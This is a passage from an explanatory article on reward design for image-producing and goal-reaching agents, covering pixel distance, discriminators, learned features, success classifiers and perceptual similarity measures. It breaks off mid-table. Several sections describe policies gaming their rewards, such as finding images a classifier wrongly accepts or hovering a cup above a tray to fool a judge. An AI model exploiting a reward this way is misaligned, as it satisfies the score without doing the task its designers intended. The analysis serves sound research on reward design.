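| Digits: Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | 283.5 | 259.7 |
| Scenes: correctness, from ten samples per instruction | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| Scenes: entropy of colours, when unspecified | 0.77 | 1.48 |
| Scenes: entropy of sizes, when unspecified | 0.09 | 0.53 |

People judged whether each 3D scene followed its instruction, and the correctness figures are presumably the average number right out of ten. The entropies cover only the correct scenes. If they use natural logarithms, the agent trained with the discriminator used the equivalent of 4.4 equally common colours out of eight, compared with 2.2 for the L2 agent, and 1.7 equally common sizes out of two, compared with 1.1.

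Those figures exaggerate the difference in variety between the policies, so the difference in correctness is the clearer result. If an agent produces only one correct scene for an instruction, the entropy is zero however varied its policy is, and two correct scenes can show at most two colours. The L2 agent produced so few correct scenes that its measured variety would be low even if its policy were varied.

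The double penalty may explain that gap. The agent starts with an empty scene and can choose to do nothing. The hidden object could be in any of 1,024 grid positions, and placing an object in the wrong one usually incurs the penalty. Leaving the scene empty will therefore often score better than following the instruction, just as the blank row beat valid images in the ten-pixel task. But SPIRAL's L2 agent also failed on 3D scenes when it could see the target, so poor search could produce the same low score, and the results can't separate the two causes.

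Digits allow a somewhat better test because the L2 agent did learn to draw things that looked like digits, though it took twice as long. Agrawal and colleagues found that its drawings for a given instruction were too alike. This fits the theory, since drawings of zero overlap a lot and one typical zero can be fairly close to most of the others. An agent that has found such a zero loses reward by varying it. The numerical evidence is thin, though. If the Inception Score covers all ten digits together, its range is 1 to 10, and both agents scored near the bottom.

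The discriminator doesn't guarantee variety. Mellor and colleagues asked agents to imitate colour photographs with a black brush of variable opacity, or greyscale photographs with an opaque black pen. The agents often drew recognisable faces, but each agent drew only minor variations on a single face. The drawings were diverse when agents used the variable brush to imitate greyscale photographs, a better match of tool and examples. The loss of variety appeared when the tools could not come close to the examples, so that even the best drawings were easy to tell from real photographs. Mellor and colleagues usually trained ten agents against one discriminator, and different agents sometimes settled on different styles, so the group's drawings varied more than any single agent's.

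### Reaching the state in a goal image

In robot control, an agent often receives a goal image from its own camera and must bring the world into the state shown in the image. The run described earlier, in which pixel distance stayed flat until the agent was near its goal, comes from *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*. A small sphere had to get around a wall that blocked three quarters of the passage between the two sides of a simulated room, and it reached the goal after four seconds. The other two tasks, one of which used a simulated robot arm, gave similar plots.

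This experiment measured pixel distance but did not train an agent on it. The agent had instead learned from a reward given only for an exact match with the goal frame. Exact matches almost never happen by chance, so the method takes a later frame from a recorded run and treats it as if it had been the goal all along. From many such examples, the network learns to estimate distance as the number of steps still needed. Along the same run, this learned distance tracked the remaining steps. In a room with a wall, even the straight-line distance between positions can be misleading, because the sphere may have to move away from the goal to get around the wall.

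Pixel distance is flat over less of the frame when the moving object looks larger. Suppose a disc moves over a plain background in a frame 64 pixels wide, and its goal is in the centre. A disc 8 pixels across overlaps its goal position from only about 5% of the frame, and the distance is constant everywhere else. A disc 24 pixels across overlaps it from about 44% of the frame. The same reward could therefore give useful guidance for moving a robot arm that fills much of the picture, but almost none for moving a small ball.

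Pixel distance sometimes works well as a reward. In *Learning-Free Methods for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Images*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Van de Kleut (2021) trained agents to reach arbitrary goal images, given only images of the environment and the goal. He concludes that the negative of the raw pixel distance is "a strong baseline" and that a policy can learn directly from pixels with this reward. This contradicts the common assumption that a pixel reward is hopeless for control, although the university's repository marks the thesis as unreviewed, so it carries less weight than a replicated result.

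Van de Kleut also tested distances between features from a network with random, untrained weights. These did better than features from trained networks such as variational autoencoders, which learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. Nair and colleagues had used such learned features for their robots because they distrusted raw pixels. The random network had learned nothing about objects or goals, so understanding the images can't be what made its distance useful. The trained networks may have done worse because they discarded small objects that hardly affect the rebuilt picture.

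In these tasks the agent sees the goal image it is scored against. A pixel reward is most likely to succeed when the camera and background also stay still and the designer wants exactly the state shown, because every pixel difference then comes from something the agent should change. If a cup anywhere on the tray would do, the agent might still learn to put it reliably in the photographed position, but that success wouldn't show how the reward scores the other positions.

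Designers can also reshape the distance. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) includes, among the rewards it compares, the following function of the pixel distance between the agent's final image x and the goal g:

r(x) = exp(−‖x − g‖²/σ)

The constant σ controls how quickly the reward falls with distance, and the researchers tuned it separately for each environment. With one known goal, σ does not affect how outputs rank, but with a hidden reference it can change which output is best. In the ten-pixel task with a random hidden reference, σ = 1 gives average rewards of 0.41 for the grey row, 0.37 for the blank and 0.22 for a valid image. With σ = 0.3, they become 0.05, 0.04 and 0.10, so the valid image ranks first. At this smaller σ, the reward behaves much like an exact-match test, but a near miss gets almost no reward, so the agent loses much of the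 guidance that made a distance attractive.

*General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks* (2025) specifies the goal with a mask instead of a target image. The mask marks the part of the camera image that the target object occupies, and the method calculates a graded reward from it without needing the distance to the object. The paper argues that agents given target images learn slowly and generalise poorly to unfamiliar objects.

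### Varying only the number of acceptable outcomes

SPIRAL's copying task always has one acceptable picture, while its successor's tasks always have many. Comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of this difference, because the agent's input, the discriminator, the commands and the images also changed. Few of these designs vary only the number of acceptable outcomes.

Agrawal and colleagues used two kinds of instruction that differ in how many scenes satisfy them. An instruction that specifies a colour and a shape leaves two sizes and 1,024 positions open, or 2,048 possible settings for the object. One that specifies a size and a shape leaves eight colours and 1,024 positions open, or 8,192 settings. They pooled the correctness scores for both kinds, so we can't tell whether the L2 agent did worse when more scenes were acceptable.

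The same 3D editor could support a cleaner experiment. Researchers would train identical agents on instructions ranging from complete descriptions, which only one scene satisfies, to loose ones, which thousands satisfy. They would reward some agents for closeness to a hidden example and others for closeness to the nearest acceptable scene, which the editor could find by rendering the alternatives. If both groups failed even on complete descriptions, the likely cause would be that pixel distance guides learning poorly. If both groups succeeded on complete descriptions, but only the agents rewarded for matching a hidden example got worse as the descriptions became looser, the cause would be the use of a single reference image.

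## Experiments: rewards learned from examples of success

Pixel distance may fail because it compares images badly, or because it compares every outcome with a single image. Some robotics researchers address the first problem by keeping the goal image but measuring distance between learned features instead of pixels. Others address the second by collecting several examples of success and training a success classifier, a network that estimates whether a new outcome meets the goal.

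### Features that can rebuild the picture

Nair and colleagues rewarded their robots based on distances between a variational autoencoder's features. They trained the network on 100 images from a randomly moving robot arm for a simulated reaching task, and on 10,000 images for harder tasks. Training also pushes the features towards a standard bell curve, so a random draw from that curve usually corresponds to a plausible scene. The robot can use these draws as practice goals, so nobody has to supply photographs until it is ready for a real task.

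In the cleanest comparison, Nair and colleagues changed only the reward on a simulated pushing task. The agent learned faster from feature distance than from pixel distance. The pixel reward may have been at a disadvantage because imagined goals have no photographs, so it had to use the network's reconstruction of each goal, which may lack detail. On a real arm, their full method left a puck 4.5 cm from its target on average, against 14.9 cm for a method with a pixel reward. The pixel-reward method also took raw images as input and practised on different goals, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the reward.

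Autoencoder features can fail to capture the object that matters. In *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019) trained agents to push a simulated rope into the shape shown in a goal image. The distance between autoencoder features fell to about zero once the gripper reached its position in the goal image, whatever the shape of the rope.

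### Features that can guide actions

*Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018) trains features for planning instead. The network encodes the current image and the goal image, starts with a random sequence of actions, and predicts the features that would result. It then adjusts the actions to bring the predicted features closer to the goal's, and repeats the prediction and adjustment 40 times. Training compares the final plan with an expert's actions and changes the features to reduce the difference. The features therefore have to be ones for which reducing the distance to the goal, step by step, leads to the expert's actions.

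When a simulated arm had to reach around obstacles, the learned distance took the obstacles into account, so some nearby places counted as further away than distant ones. An agent rewarded with this distance succeeded about 70% of the time and clearly beat one that used autoencoder features. In another test, a four-legged robot did much better with the learned distance than with the straight-line distance to a known goal position. Srinivas and colleagues call pixel rewards "uninformative and overconstrained", but they compared their features only with other rewards and did not train an agent on pixel distance.

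Expert demonstrations are expensive, so Yu and colleagues treated any random sequence of actions as an expert demonstration of how to reach wherever it ended. Many sequences can end in the same place, and training with squared error would make the network average them, which is the blurring problem with actions instead of pixels. They added random inputs so the network could represent several different plans. They also tested pixel distance, which struggled in simulated reaching and failed on the rope task, while their own features worked on both.

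*Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* describes DISCERN, which learns features through a guessing game. The agent receives a goal image and acts for a fixed time. A second network then looks at the final image and has to pick out the goal from a set that also contains decoys. Let s_g be the similarity between the features of the final image and those of the true goal, and s_k the similarity to decoy k. Training raises

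log [exp(βs_g) / (exp(βs_g) + Σ exp(βs_k))]

where the sum covers the decoys and β is a constant. The agent's reward is s_g, or zero if s_g is negative, and its formula changes as the features improve.

DISCERN's game favours features of things the agent can control. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine among fish, the final positions of the fish carry no information about which goal the agent had, so the agent learned to match the submarine's position and ignore the fish. Agents trained with the same learning method on either the exponential pixel reward described earlier or a discriminator like SPIRAL's did not reliably reach goals in Seaquest or a second Atari game. On simulated control tasks, DISCERN did better than these alternatives in several cases but not all.

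### What one goal image leaves out

Better features can reduce the effect of irrelevant differences between images, though not always the differences one would expect. Yu and colleagues say that pixel distance is sensitive to lighting, camera exposure and stray objects, but they suspect that changes in lighting and camera angle also made their autoencoder perform worse on a real robot.

Features trained for control have a further problem when many outcomes satisfy the goal. They preserve what the robot can change, and the valid outcomes differ mainly in things the robot can change, since otherwise it couldn't choose between them. For example, a robot that has to put a cup on a tray needs features that record where the cup is. If the target image shows the cup near one edge of the tray, the distance can still rank a cup just off that edge above one at the tray's far end.

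Training can also remove something that matters from the reward. In a DISCERN control task with a pole attached to a moving cart, the agent learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. If an agent can't yet control an object, the object's final position carries no information about the goal, as with the fish. The reward may then stop depending on that object, and the agent has no reason to learn to move it. In a 3D room, the agent learned to reproduce the walls and horizon in the goal image without reaching the place where the image was taken.

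### Learning the goal from five examples

Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, trained a classifier to recognise success in each new task from five example images. A classifier that has seen only successes could label every image a success, so they first trained it on many other tasks for which they had examples of both success and failure.

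Each round of this earlier training begins with shared network settings θ and five successes from one task. The network takes a small step that makes it more likely to accept those five:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here L is the error on the five successes, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α is the step size. The researchers then test θ′ on other images from the same task, including failures, and adjust θ so that the same step would lead to fewer mistakes. After training on enough tasks, one step on five successes from a new task produces a usable classifier for it, without any examples of failure from that task.

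This process can teach the network which differences usually don't matter. In the object-arranging tasks, the training images showed the robot arm in random positions, so the arm's position didn't help predict success. In the rope-shaping tasks, examples of the same shape appeared in different places and colours.

Xie and colleagues compared the classifier with two distance rewards. In the rope tests, they lined up the centres of the finished rope and the goal rope, then measured the average distance between corresponding pearls. In a navigation test, an agent had to find a particular object in a simulated 3D room, and a person judged whether it had succeeded.

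| Reward | Rope: median distance (middle half of results) | Navigation: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.54 (0.34–0.70) | 33.0% |
| Autoencoder features | 0.59 (0.50–0.69) | 44.0% |
| Success classifier | 0.27 (0.18–0.34) | 77.8% |
| True rope positions | 0.16 (0.13–0.23) | Not tested |

All the image-based rewards had the same five examples. The two distance rewards used whichever example was closest, which is the nearest-image rule from the theory applied to an incomplete list. Having several references therefore doesn't explain the classifier's lead. More likely, the classifier learned what to compare from labelled images of earlier tasks (360 for the rope), a kind of training that pixel distance doesn't need.

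Xie and colleagues say pixel distance did reasonably well on the rope, which they attribute to clean simulated images and a fixed background. The classifier still did much better. Three quarters of its results were at or below a distance of 0.34, compared with only about a quarter of the pixel results. Pixel distance failed in a later simulated rope experiment by Yu and colleagues, so clean images don't guarantee even reasonable performance. Yu and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and only one goal image, and either could explain the difference.

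The navigation test has no fixed background, because the whole view shifts when the agent turns. A trial counted as a success if the target object appeared in the lower third of the agent's view. Many positions and angles satisfy this, so the view didn't have to match a particular image. Both features put pixel distance at a disadvantage, so the low score doesn't show how much each contributed.

A real robot arm had to put two unfamiliar objects into a given arrangement, such as one to the left of the other. A planner predicted the images that would result from possible actions, and the classifier scored those images. The researchers found that the planner caused about half of the failures on single arrangements, and estimated that it could complete at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable reward. These figures imply that classifier errors caused failure in about 15% of the tasks, but this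 estimate is rough because there were only 20 tasks. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene was a common cause of failure.

### When a policy exploits the classifier

Xie and colleagues found that the probabilities their classifier produced were not always reliable, so they gave no reward when the probability was below a chosen threshold and used the probability as the reward when it was above. This reduces the reward for doubtful outcomes, but it also removes some of the guidance that a graded reward provides.

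The threshold did not prevent the policy from exploiting the classifier. In most of the rope tasks where the policy did badly, it still raised the classifier's score by finding images that the classifier wrongly accepted. As with the overoptimised reward models described earlier, the policy could produce outcomes unlike those in the original training data.

One response is to keep training the classifier on what the policy does. Xie and colleagues suggest finding new negative examples and repeatedly retraining the reward, and cite VICE as a method of this kind. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which learns rewards from samples of desired goal states, without demonstrations of how to reach them. VICE treats the agent's task as making a desired event likely, instead of collecting as much reward as possible.

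The ten-pixel task can illustrate the general idea. Suppose the classifier relies on total brightness and wrongly accepts the grey row. The policy has discovered this and produces the grey row 90% of the time, and a valid image with pixel 7 white the other 10%. An update could then work as follows:

1. The policy produces 100 images, and the training program labels all of them as negatives without checking whether they meet the goal.
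2. The program adds 100 images from the designer's examples of success, ten copies of each valid image, and labels them as positives.
3. The classifier trains on both groups. Its loss is −log D(x) for each positive and −log(1 − D(x)) for each negative, where D(x) is its score for image x.
4. The policy trains on the new scores, and the cycle begins again.

If the classifier can score every image separately, its best score for an image is the share of that image's copies that came from the designer's examples.

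| Image | Copies among examples | Copies among policy outcomes | Best new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey row | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Pixel 7 white | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Each of the other nine valid images | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The update removes the reward for the grey row without anyone having to notice or describe the exploit. The policy now gets more reward for any valid image than for the grey row.

### When the classifier rejects success

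The same update lowered the score for the pixel 7 image, although that image is valid. If the policy then produces only that image, the next update has 10 copies labeled positive and 100 labeled negative, and the score falls to about 0.09. The policy is now right every time, but its reward is lower than when it was usually wrong.

The falling score can help a designer who wants variety. The other nine valid images still have a score of 1, so the policy can earn more reward by reaching them. If it reaches all ten equally often, each image appears ten times in each group and gets 0.5, because the classifier can no longer separate the policy's successes from the examples. But if a robot only needs to put one cup on one tray, the falling score may push it away from a reliable solution for no benefit.

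The problem is worse for a success that the designer left out of the examples. Suppose the examples omit the image with pixel 10 white, and the policy discovers it. Every copy is then a negative, so its best score is 0, the same as the grey row's. A real classifier doesn't score each image separately, and it may accept a new cup position that lies between positions in the examples. But each time the policy produces that position, it becomes another negative example that trains the classifier to reject it.

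Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) studied a closely related problem in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator compares an agent's behaviour with expert demonstrations. As the agent improves, more of its attempts succeed, but the discriminator still learns to give these successes low scores. They found that this mislabelling significantly hinders learning and proposed a way to reduce the effect, which they tested in BabyAI, a simulated environment. Their discriminator scored whole episodes instead of final outcomes, so the result supports the concern about VICE only by analogy.

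Part of the problem has a mathematical solution. VICE extends inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The survey of reward models by Yu and colleagues describes a version in which the discriminator takes account of how likely the policy is to produce each outcome. In a task with a single choice, it has the form

D(x) = exp(f(x)) / [exp(f(x)) + π(x)]

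Here π(x) is the policy's probability of producing x, and f(x) is the learned reward. If p(x) is the fraction of examples equal to x, the best discriminator is p(x)/[p(x) + π(x)]. Comparing the two expressions gives f(x) = log p(x), which doesn't depend on the policy. In the ten-pixel task, each image in the full set of examples has a reward of log 0.1, however often the policy produces it.

This version also gives the policy a bonus for randomness. Its best policy produces each outcome as often as it appears in the examples, so it avoids mode collapse if the examples are varied. But if 90 of 100 photographs show the cup on the left of the tray, the best policy puts it there 90% of the time. Correcting for repeated outcomes also doesn't help with successes missing from the examples. For the image with pixel 10 white, p(x) is zero, so the ideal reward is minus infinity.

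### Judging success from a description

A written description can cover outcomes that nobody has photographed. The survey by Yu and colleagues gives a general form of feature distance in which one network can encode the outcome and another the goal, so the goal could be the sentence "a cup on the tray" instead of a photograph. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, make this practical. Some methods use the similarity between camera images and a task description as the reward. Others use the model to judge which of two images better matches the task, then train a reward model on those judgments. Designers can use an existing model unchanged or train it further on their own domain.

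Replacing the reference image with a description doesn't guarantee that the model will judge each image correctly. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. If a new policy succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts about 10 successes and 50 failures, so only about 16% of the accepted attempts are real successes. This makes learning noisy, but if the mistakes are random, a success still earns 0.95 on average and a failure 0.05, so training should still favour success.

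A judge with the same error rates can reward a failure more than a success. Suppose one in 20 failures in the test set shows a cup held just above the tray, and the judge always accepts those images but rejects every other failure. Holding the cup above the tray then earns 1 every time, while putting it down earns 0.95 on average. The best policy for this reward never completes the task, even though the judge was right about 95% of successes and 95% of failures in the test set. To detect this, the designer has to measure the error rate again on the outcomes the trained policy produces.

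## Human judgements: do people agree with the distance?

To check a distance against human judgement, researchers can show people the outputs and compare their judgements with the scores. Sometimes a glance at the images is enough. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways and calculated how far each version was from the original. Mean squared error (MSE) is squared pixel distance divided by the number of pixels. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns instead of separate pixels and gives 1 to a perfect match. CW-SSIM is a variant of SSIM.

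| Change to the photograph | MSE (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | CW-SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform change in brightness | 309 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 309 | 0.576 | 0.814 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Blur | 308 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| Small shift to the right | 871 | 0.404 | 0.933 |
| Small clockwise rotation | 577 | 0.551 | 0.916 |

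The first four versions have almost the same squared error, but they look very different. The shifted photograph has nearly three times the error of the blurred one, although Wang and Bovik judge its loss of quality to be negligible. The shifted photograph is a valid variant if the designer doesn't care exactly where the face is, yet both MSE and SSIM rank it below damaged images.

Mean squared error does not depend on how the errors are arranged. Adding 20 brightness levels to every pixel makes a picture brighter, while adding 20 to some pixels at random and subtracting 20 from the others covers it in noise, but both changes give an error of 400.

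Wang and Bovik chose those changes by hand, but they also used a program to search for examples. It started from a noisy image and adjusted it repeatedly, raising SSIM in one run and lowering it in another, while holding the squared error constant. The two final images differed greatly in quality, but both would receive the same reward if it were based on squared error.

### A worse pixel score and a better rating

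In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) asked 26 people to rate photographs that different methods had enlarged fourfold, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The raters first practised on examples of crude enlargements and originals. The researchers had trained one network, SRResNet, to minimise squared error, and another, SRGAN, using a feature distance combined with a discriminator's score.

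The pixel score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log₁₀(L²/MSE), where L is the range of possible pixel values. It is measured in decibels, and a higher figure means a lower squared error. These are the results for a set of 100 photographs:

| Version | Pixel score (dB) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (repeats pixels) | 25.02 | 1.11 |
| Bicubic (smooth interpolation) | 25.94 | 1.47 |
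| SRResNet | 27.58 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | 3.56 |
| Original photograph | Perfect | 4.46 |

SRGAN had a lower pixel score than bicubic interpolation, a simple formula with no training. It also scored 2.42 decibels below SRResNet, which means its squared error was about 75% higher. Yet people rated SRGAN's images higher than SRResNet's, closing nearly three fifths of the gap in ratings between SRResNet and the originals. We would expect this kind of conflict from Blau and Michaeli's theorem on distortion and realism.

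However, Ledig and colleagues tested seven methods besides SRGAN, and the pixel score ranked those seven in exactly the same order as the raters did on all three sets of photographs. Anyone who had checked the score only on those methods would have concluded that it predicted human opinion very well, but it failed on SRGAN, which was trained in a different way. A reward that designers validate on existing systems may also fail when they train a new one on it.

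Ledig and colleagues also tried different combinations of training scores, so their ratings help separate the effect of the distance from that of the discriminator. On a set of 14 photographs, the averages were:

| Distance used in training | Without a discriminator | With a discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 2.98 | 3.43 |
| Feature distance, early layers | 3.15 | 3.57 |

Replacing pixels with features added about 0.15 to the rating, while adding the discriminator added more than 0.4. The discriminator also made the larger difference on a smaller set of five photographs. Some of that difference may come from extra training, because the discriminator versions started from the finished SRResNet. With a discriminator, features from deeper layers raised the rating to 3.72 on the 14 photographs, but on the five they scored 3.58, below the 3.78 for early-layer features. Changing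 the distance probably helped somewhat, but less than adding a score that was learned during training.

The raters judged how good each picture looked and didn't have to check whether its details were correct, so a convincing patch of invented fur could be rated as highly as accurate fur.

### Building a distance from people's choices

If pixel distance disagrees with people, a designer can fit a distance to their judgements. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) did this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. For each question, they made two altered copies of a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and asked a person which copy was closer to the original. People usually answered in about three seconds. The altered copies included blurred, noisy and shifted patches, and some that neural networks had processed. The dataset holds about 484,000 of these choices,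 plus 28,800 answers from a separate test in which people said whether two patches were the same.

The resulting measure is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It passes both patches through a network and compares the network's internal responses:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗ − y₀ₗ)‖²

Here yₗ and y₀ₗ are the responses at one position in layer l for the two patches, scaled to a standard length. The inner sum covers all Hₗ × Wₗ positions in the layer. The weights wₗ multiply the responses one by one (⊙) and set how much each kind of response matters. In the simplest version, the network has already learned to classify photographs and stays fixed, and only the weights wₗ are fitted to people's choices. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, this means fitting 1,152 weights. During training, a small additional network turns the two distances into a predicted choice.

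The table gives the percentage of individual human choices that each measure matched. Guessing would match 50%. The second column covers outputs of real methods for enlarging, deblurring, colouring and interpolating images, and the third covers colouring alone.

| Measure | All tests | Real methods | Colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, fitted weights) | 69.8 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
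| AlexNet features, equal weights | 68.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Features from a network with random weights | 64.3 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| Squared pixel distance | 63.2 | 60.3 | 63.5 |
| SSIM | 63.1 | 59.8 | 58.1 |

LPIPS closed about 60% of the gap between pixel distance and people in matching human judgements. Most of the gain came from the classifier's features, and fitting the weights added less than a point. LPIPS improved on pixel distance by 6.8 points for enlarging images but only 1.8 for colouring them. Colouring is also the task here where a result can most obviously differ from the original and still be plausible, since a car in a black-and-white photograph could have been red or blue.

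People's score of 73.9% reflects real disagreement about which patch is closer, so a measure could beat it by predicting the majority's choice. Suppose four people in five choose the first patch. A person drawn from the same group matches another's choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a measure that always picks the first patch matches 80% of the time.

Random features matched human judgements barely better than pixels did here, although they worked well as a reward in Van de Kleut's control tasks. A distance can evidently guide an agent's search without closely matching human judgement.

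Zhang and colleagues found that fitting a distance measure more closely to human choices could make it less accurate on kinds of image it hadn't learned from. When they let training adjust the whole of AlexNet instead of only the weights on its features, agreement with people rose from 78.7% to 80.6% on the artificial alterations. On the real methods it fell from 65.3% to 64.3%, which was lower than the score for the untouched features. This happened without anyone optimising against the measure.

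### Whole pictures and easy choices

LPIPS works on patches, which its designers kept small so that people would concentrate on fine detail rather than on what the picture shows. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted to compare whole pictures that differ in pose, layout or the number of objects. They used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three pictures, each set from the same short prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. People chose which of two pictures in a set was more similar to the third, the reference.

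The researchers kept only sets with at least six votes, all in agreement. That left 20,019 sets, with an average of seven votes each. They then combined the features of three large vision models and adjusted a small share of the models' parameters so that the picture people had chosen came out closer to the reference by a margin. The finished measure, DreamSim, matched people's choices 96.16% of the time on this kind of data. DINO, one of the three models, matched them about 90% of the time without adjustment, and LPIPS did worse than DINO.

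The 96% figure, set beside LPIPS's 70%, doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. Fu and colleagues discarded every set on which people disagreed, so human agreement on their data is 100%. If 85% of people favour one picture, seven independent votes are unanimous only about a third of the time, so the filter removes most of the contested cases. The researchers reasonably wanted instinctive judgements that everyone shares, but contested cases are often those where two pictures resemble the reference in different ways.

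Fu and colleagues found that DreamSim depends heavily on the objects in the foreground, though it still responds to colour and layout. This would suit a designer who wants the right object and doesn't mind the background, but it might not suit someone arranging a scene.

A vision model that is better at recognising objects doesn't always give distances that match human judgement better. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues concluded that features better at recognising objects are also better at predicting human judgements of similarity. Fu and colleagues cite later work in which this eventually stops being true as recognition improves.

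### "Closer to the reference" is a different question

The reference photograph described earlier shows a cup near one edge of a tray. Many people would reasonably say that a cup just off that edge looks more like the photograph than a cup at the far end of the tray does, even though they would also say that only the second cup is on the tray. A measure that perfectly predicted these similarity judgements would therefore give the failure a higher reward than the success.

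High agreement with people is therefore evidence that a distance measures resemblance well, but it supports using the distance as a reward only if the designer wants resemblance. The forced-choice data above don't record whether either picture met a goal.

Pictures can resemble each other in different respects. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, which depends on whether colour or shape matters. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) tested this with about a million judgements in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*. They showed people three pictures and asked which was the odd one out in a particular respect, such as lighting, pose or background. Five people judged each set of pictures in each respect, and the researchers dropped a respect for a given set when three or more people couldn't tell which picture was the odd one out.

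Wang and colleagues object that L2, SSIM, LPIPS and DreamSim each reduce all these aspects to one number. Their measure, TPIPS, is a vision-language model that scores how similar two pictures are in an aspect specified in text. They fine-tuned it because even the strongest existing vision-language models often failed to match human judgements of specified aspects. TPIPS came closer to those judgements, including on outputs from 17 image-processing methods that weren't in its training data.

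Naming the aspect gives the designer some of the control that the total-brightness measure gave in the ten-pixel task. For a drawing of a seven, comparing which digit it shows would work much better than comparing overall likeness, and slant would no longer count against a drawing. The designer still has to know which aspects matter, and some goals are awkward to express as sameness in any aspect. For example, two cups satisfy the goal "at least one cup on the tray" but differ in number from a reference with one cup.

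Judgements also vary with the task and the person. *CLPIPS* (2026) argues that general similarity measures still fail to reproduce these judgements. It fine-tunes LPIPS on people's image rankings from a task where they rewrote prompts to regenerate a picture.

### Valid variants and trained systems

Textures are a clear test of how a distance treats valid variants. Two crops from the same photograph of gravel have stones in different places, so their pixels don't match, but both are good examples of that gravel. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of such crops with pairs made of one real crop and one generated image. Of the measures tested, which included LPIPS and another learned distance called DISTS, DreamSim most consistently gave the smallest distance to two real crops. The researchers assumed that people would see the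 real crops as closest, and did not test the measures against new human ratings. The result still shows that a distance can tolerate large pixel differences that don't change the kind of thing shown.

In other tasks, we can see only whether the distance ranks whole systems sensibly. *What Comes Next?* (2026) evaluates systems that continue an illustrated story. Across 32 configurations, the average DreamSim distance from the real next picture had a correlation of −0.910 with an image score from three judges, so systems with smaller distances generally scored higher. The correlation with the judges' score for the integrated result was weaker, at −0.728, and the paper warns that the distance doesn't directly measure whether the story continues properly.

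Distance to one picture may work so well here, even though a story can continue in many ways, because averages over whole systems can hide bad rankings of individual outputs. In the ten-pixel task with a hidden reference, a system that draws a random valid image has an average squared distance of 1.8, and one that produces random black and white rows averages 5. The distance ranks these two correctly, but a system that always produces the blank image averages 1 and beats both. If nobody has built the blank system yet, the correlation between distance and quality can look excellent, but training on the distance is likely to produce that system.

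For that reason, we can't use any of these correlations to predict how LPIPS or DreamSim will behave once the distance becomes a training reward. *LipSim* (2023) presents a similarity measure with provable robustness, and Wang and colleagues list other robust measures, designed to withstand shifts or small deliberate disturbances. Such measures reduce the risk that a tiny, meaningless change will earn a better score, but they don't help when the distance is working as intended and the reference is only one of many good answers.

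### Replies in a conversation

The same problem occurs in dialogue, where many replies are usually suitable. A common automatic score counts the words a reply shares with a reference reply. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) found only weak agreement between scores of this kind and human ratings.

If someone writes, "Are you coming to dinner on Friday?", and the reference reply is "Yes, I will be there at seven," we can score each reply by the share of its words that appear in the reference.

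| Reply | Suitable? | Score with one reference | Score after adding "Sorry, I am away that night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, I will be seven. | No | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Sorry, my train gets in too late. | Yes | 0/7 | 1/7 |

The last column uses whichever reference gives the higher score. The suitable reply scores slightly higher than before because it shares the word "sorry" with the new reference. The nonsensical reply keeps its perfect score. Extra references can raise a score but never lower one, so they improve the ranking only when good replies gain more than bad ones. They should help most when there are few enough acceptable answers to list. For open conversation, the list would be far from complete, as it was for drawings of sevens.

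A language model acting as a judge could read the invitation and the reply without a reference. Neither a yes nor a no would then lose marks for differing from a reference reply. For a factual question, though, the judge needs the correct answer, which a reference supplies. Whether to show the judge a reference may therefore depend on its purpose. A reference is useful as evidence of what is true, but harmful if the judge treats one person's Friday plans as the only correct reply.

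### When a sharp detail is worse than a blur

Human raters' preferences, which this section has so far used to judge pixel distance, are dangerous to rely on in some uses. Ledig and colleagues themselves note that methods which invent finer detail may be less suitable for medicine or surveillance. A radiologist needs to know what was in the patient, and an excellent-looking picture doesn't help if its most striking feature isn't real.

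Suppose a scan is so noisy that one spot has a 30% chance of being a lesion, shown as white (1), and a 70% chance of being healthy tissue, shown as black (0). A system that minimises squared error shows a faint grey spot with a value of 0.3. A perfectly realistic system picks between the two possibilities at random, showing a white lesion 30% of the time and healthy tissue the other 70%.

| Restoration | Invents a lesion | Hides a real lesion | Average squared error |
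|---|---|---|---|
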